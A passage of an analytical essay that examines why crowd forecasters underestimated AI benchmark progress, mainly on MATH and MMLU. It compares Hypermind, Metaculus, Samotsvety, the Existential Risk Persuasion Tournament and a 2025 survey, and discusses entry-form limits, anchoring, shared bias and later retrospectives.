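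Over the four years of the contest, computing power would grow about 214-fold if it doubled every 6.2 months, compared with more than 13,000-fold under the older estimate. A forecaster who started from the older estimate would therefore predict a figure some 60 times higher. The updated analysis covers the years before the contest, so it can show that the crowd relied on a doubtful trend, but not how far off the crowd's forecasts were.

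Newcomers did at least find the money to compete. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, counts as a newcomer under the contest's definition. By late 2026 it had more computing capacity in one place than any of the five established organisations the definition excluded, though that does not show how large an experiment any newcomer had run by June 2025.

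## Why did the crowd miss, and did other forecasters do better?

The crowd's worst errors were its 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU and its 2023 forecast for MMLU. Participants, readers and Steinhardt have blamed Hypermind's entry form, the small prizes, outdated forecasts and the forecasters' limited knowledge of AI. Some of these explanations fit the MMLU errors fairly well, but none explains the MATH error, because forecasters with a better form and better pay also made it.

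### The entry form

Hypermind's form capped the standard deviation of each forecast, a measure of how far its probability spreads around the centre, and the cap varied by question. Forecasters also couldn't combine several distributions, which Metaculus allows. Someone who thought the MATH record would probably rise slowly, but might jump after a breakthrough, couldn't enter a large peak near 12% and a small one near 50%.

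Eli Lifland, the contestant who complained about the lack of discussion, published his forecasts and wrote that he would have liked to make them substantially wider. After the first results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if the form had been less restrictive, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd. He blamed the form much less for his miss on MATH, where he hadn't used all the width it allowed. He was 90% sure that even with a less restrictive form, the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave the record a 5% chance of beating.

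The cap also can't explain much of the error in the central forecasts, because widening a distribution equally on both sides doesn't move its median.

Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Their software let them enter any distribution they liked. They were more pessimistic than Hypermind's crowd. They thought it about 75% likely that the best score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, which Minerva reached in June 2022. Their median for 2026 must therefore have been below 50.3%, whereas Hypermind's crowd expected 52% by 2025.

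### Errors in the same direction

Averaging cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose three people had guessed 8%, 12% and 18% for MATH in 2022. These invented guesses average 12.7%, the same as the crowd's real forecast. Against the result of 50.3%, their squared errors are about 1,789, 1,467 and 1,043, or 1,433 on average. The variance of the guesses is only 17. By the diversity theorem, the crowd's squared error is the difference:

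*1,433 − 17 = 1,416*

Diversity removes just over 1% of the error. One bold forecaster couldn't have corrected this group's average either, because if the first two kept their guesses, the third would have had to guess 131% to raise the average to 50.3%.

A larger crowd would not have helped if its members shared the same bias. Questions in the Metaculus tournament that ran alongside Hypermind's first contest attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no correlation between the number of forecasters and the accuracy of the forecast.

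Forecasters leaned the same way on MATH partly because they had the same evidence. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would probably require better algorithms. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

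One reader of Steinhardt's first review gave a good reason to doubt this evidence. In 2021, the reader recalled, researchers had published MATH results for only two models, and had not yet tried having a model reason in steps or choose the most common of its many answers. A record of 6.9% after so few attempts was a poor guide to what was possible. The reader also cited LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as it did on MATH, though the reader admitted to arguing with hindsight.

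The crowd's four MATH forecasts imply that the record score would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 each year, so the crowd did not assume a straight-line rise. But in the first year the record grew by a factor of 7.3.

### Anchoring, stale forecasts and effort

A participant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record beside each question, and thought this probably pulled less knowledgeable forecasters down towards it. The 2023 MMLU forecast fits that explanation, since the median was only 5 points above the existing record. But showing people the current score doesn't always have this effect. A survey about AI in 2025 also gave its participants the current figures, and their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, compared with an actual result of 40.7%, according to Epoch AI.

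The same participant wondered whether the 2023 forecasts included old ones that people had never updated. Old forecasts can't explain the 2022 errors, because everyone had forecast within about two months of the launch. The problem can't have been severe for MATH in 2023 either, because the median rose from 21% to 64.1%, which is possible only if updated forecasts carried at least about half the weight. Fewer people may have updated their MMLU forecasts, where the first year's surprise was smaller.

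Steinhardt came to suspect that Hypermind's forecasters weren't especially good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. The payouts were so small that few people had a financial reason to spend a day on a question. Lack of skill or effort is a weak explanation for the miss on MATH, since Steinhardt knew the subject well and had expected even less progress than the forecasters did. It is a much better explanation for MMLU in 2023, when the crowd's median stayed below a figure anyone could reach by combining two published results.

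Some of the best-informed people could not help the crowd. The participant who complained about anchoring sat out the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. One reader objected that insiders ought to bet because it makes the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that people who have promised a company secrecy can't trade on what it tells them. The second reader is right about the obligation, and it limits any public crowd's forecasts of AI, because laboratories know their results before they publish them.

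Prizes may have made the forecasts worse by discouraging people from sharing what they knew. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere describes this as a common fault of scoring rules and suggests grouping forecasters into teams. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, which works as a group, and the team polls in Atanasov's experiments also did well.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gives mixed evidence on how much discussion helps forecasters. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, largely because they had overlooked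 Minerva. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stage. At least one forecaster cited Steinhardt's review as a warning not to underestimate progress.

On another question, the specialists started with much higher estimates of what the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost, then lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. Both groups ended up at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that a single run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. If that prediction was roughly right, the discussion made the specialists' forecasts worse.

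Sempere also suspects that good forecasters learn habits that work badly for AI. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, which takes 50 years on average, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2%. Forecasters who build their reputations on short-term political questions may therefore be rewarded for expecting little to change. The persuasion tournament gives this some support. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, but that rule was badly wrong on AI.

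### Steinhardt's ranking of forecasters

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. He was slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. When he compared the available forecasts a year later, he ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts from the persuasion tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

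Steinhardt made his MATH forecast by listing ways a system might improve and estimating how much each would add. Choosing better among a system's many answers might add 8 points, more mathematical training data about 5, and better prompts 3 to 5. He later guessed that about 11 points of the actual gain came from a larger and better-trained model, and another 8 from training it on worked solutions. He had underestimated the first because he forgot that the next model would have more data as well as being larger. Still, his list gave him a reason to expect a large rise, which the old trend alone could not.

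The ranking is shaky because Hypermind's last place depends on one question, MMLU. Hypermind did well on MATH, with a median 5.5 points below the result. Metaculus shows a median of 76.3% for the same question, which was 6.7 points too high. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges for two independent results has a 19% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). The MMLU and MATH results weren't independent, since versions of GPT-4 set both records.

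Hypermind's record looks worse over both years. Three of the six results that Steinhardt reported fell outside its 90% ranges. If the results were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would have at least three such misses only about 1.6% of the time. That calculation is less reliable because the MATH and MMLU results are linked and the 2023 results for the other two benchmarks are missing.

The forecasts were also made at different times. Hypermind's crowd had about four weeks longer than Steinhardt and Metaculus, which makes its MMLU error harder to excuse. The persuasion tournament's forecasts dated from around July and October 2022, and none was for 2023. Steinhardt judged them by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for the same year. Metaculus was therefore both one of the forecasters being compared and the standard for judging two of the others.

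Steinhardt and Planned Obsolescence both call the Hypermind crowd "superforecasters". The name is misleading because anyone could enter the contest, so the crowd's errors are not evidence about people with the forecasting record the term normally implies.

### The persuasion tournament's results

Superforecasters in the usual sense did take part in the persuasion tournament, and its AI questions have since come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

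| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results support Steinhardt's decision to rank the experts above the superforecasters, this time without relying on Metaculus. Both groups still underestimated progress on all four. Metaculus forecasters also underestimated progress on the Olympiad. After Minerva, they moved their expected date for an AI gold medal from about ten years away to about seven, and AI systems reached that level in three. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got full marks in July 2026.

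The experts' advantage may come from optimism as much as knowledge. Across all 38 questions, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People who expect rapid progress look well informed when it happens, so it is hard to tell from four AI questions how much the experts' knowledge helped.

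The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

### Is underestimation general?

Older forecasts of AI progress erred in both directions. Machine-learning experts surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language. In a repeat of the survey in mid-2022, experts expected some milestones to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months.

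Prieto's 2023 review of Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. By then, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias either way, but they weren't very good. About 70% beat a forecast that treats every answer in the range as equally likely, and their average score was well below the site's usual standard.

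That review covers a period that ended before or soon after GPT-4's release. Forecasters have since had several years of rapid progress to learn from, and the survey about 2025 suggests that some of them did. Its 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

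| Question | Figure at the outset | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

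When the recorded OSWorld result was still 66.3%, Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly good, with Cybench the exception. The corrected result doubles the OSWorld error to 12.6 points, so two of the five medians were clearly too low, two were almost exactly right, and one was too high.

This is a much better record than Hypermind's in 2022, but the task was easier. The forecasts looked only a year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% during the survey. Many participants had therefore already seen a leap like the one the Hypermind crowd missed on MATH. Hypermind's own MATH forecast was good after Minerva appeared.

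Some of the Cybench forecasters had expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores in computer security, for fear of attracting scrutiny. Others hadn't extrapolated the trend. The survey's starting figure for OpenAI's revenue was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling an up-to-date total would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

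Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

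Todd's own forecasts show how much predictions depend on who is asked. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most others on his forecasting panel. Participants in the 2025 survey had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025. The highest score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Hypermind's crowd avoided the second mistake on MATH. Its 2023 MMLU forecast looks more like the first mistake, because the crowd expected progress to slow sharply after a year of rapid gains.

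Todd's review covers forecasts he chose, including his own, so it can't show how common underestimation is. It also includes forecasts that were not too low. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and he finds they were right.
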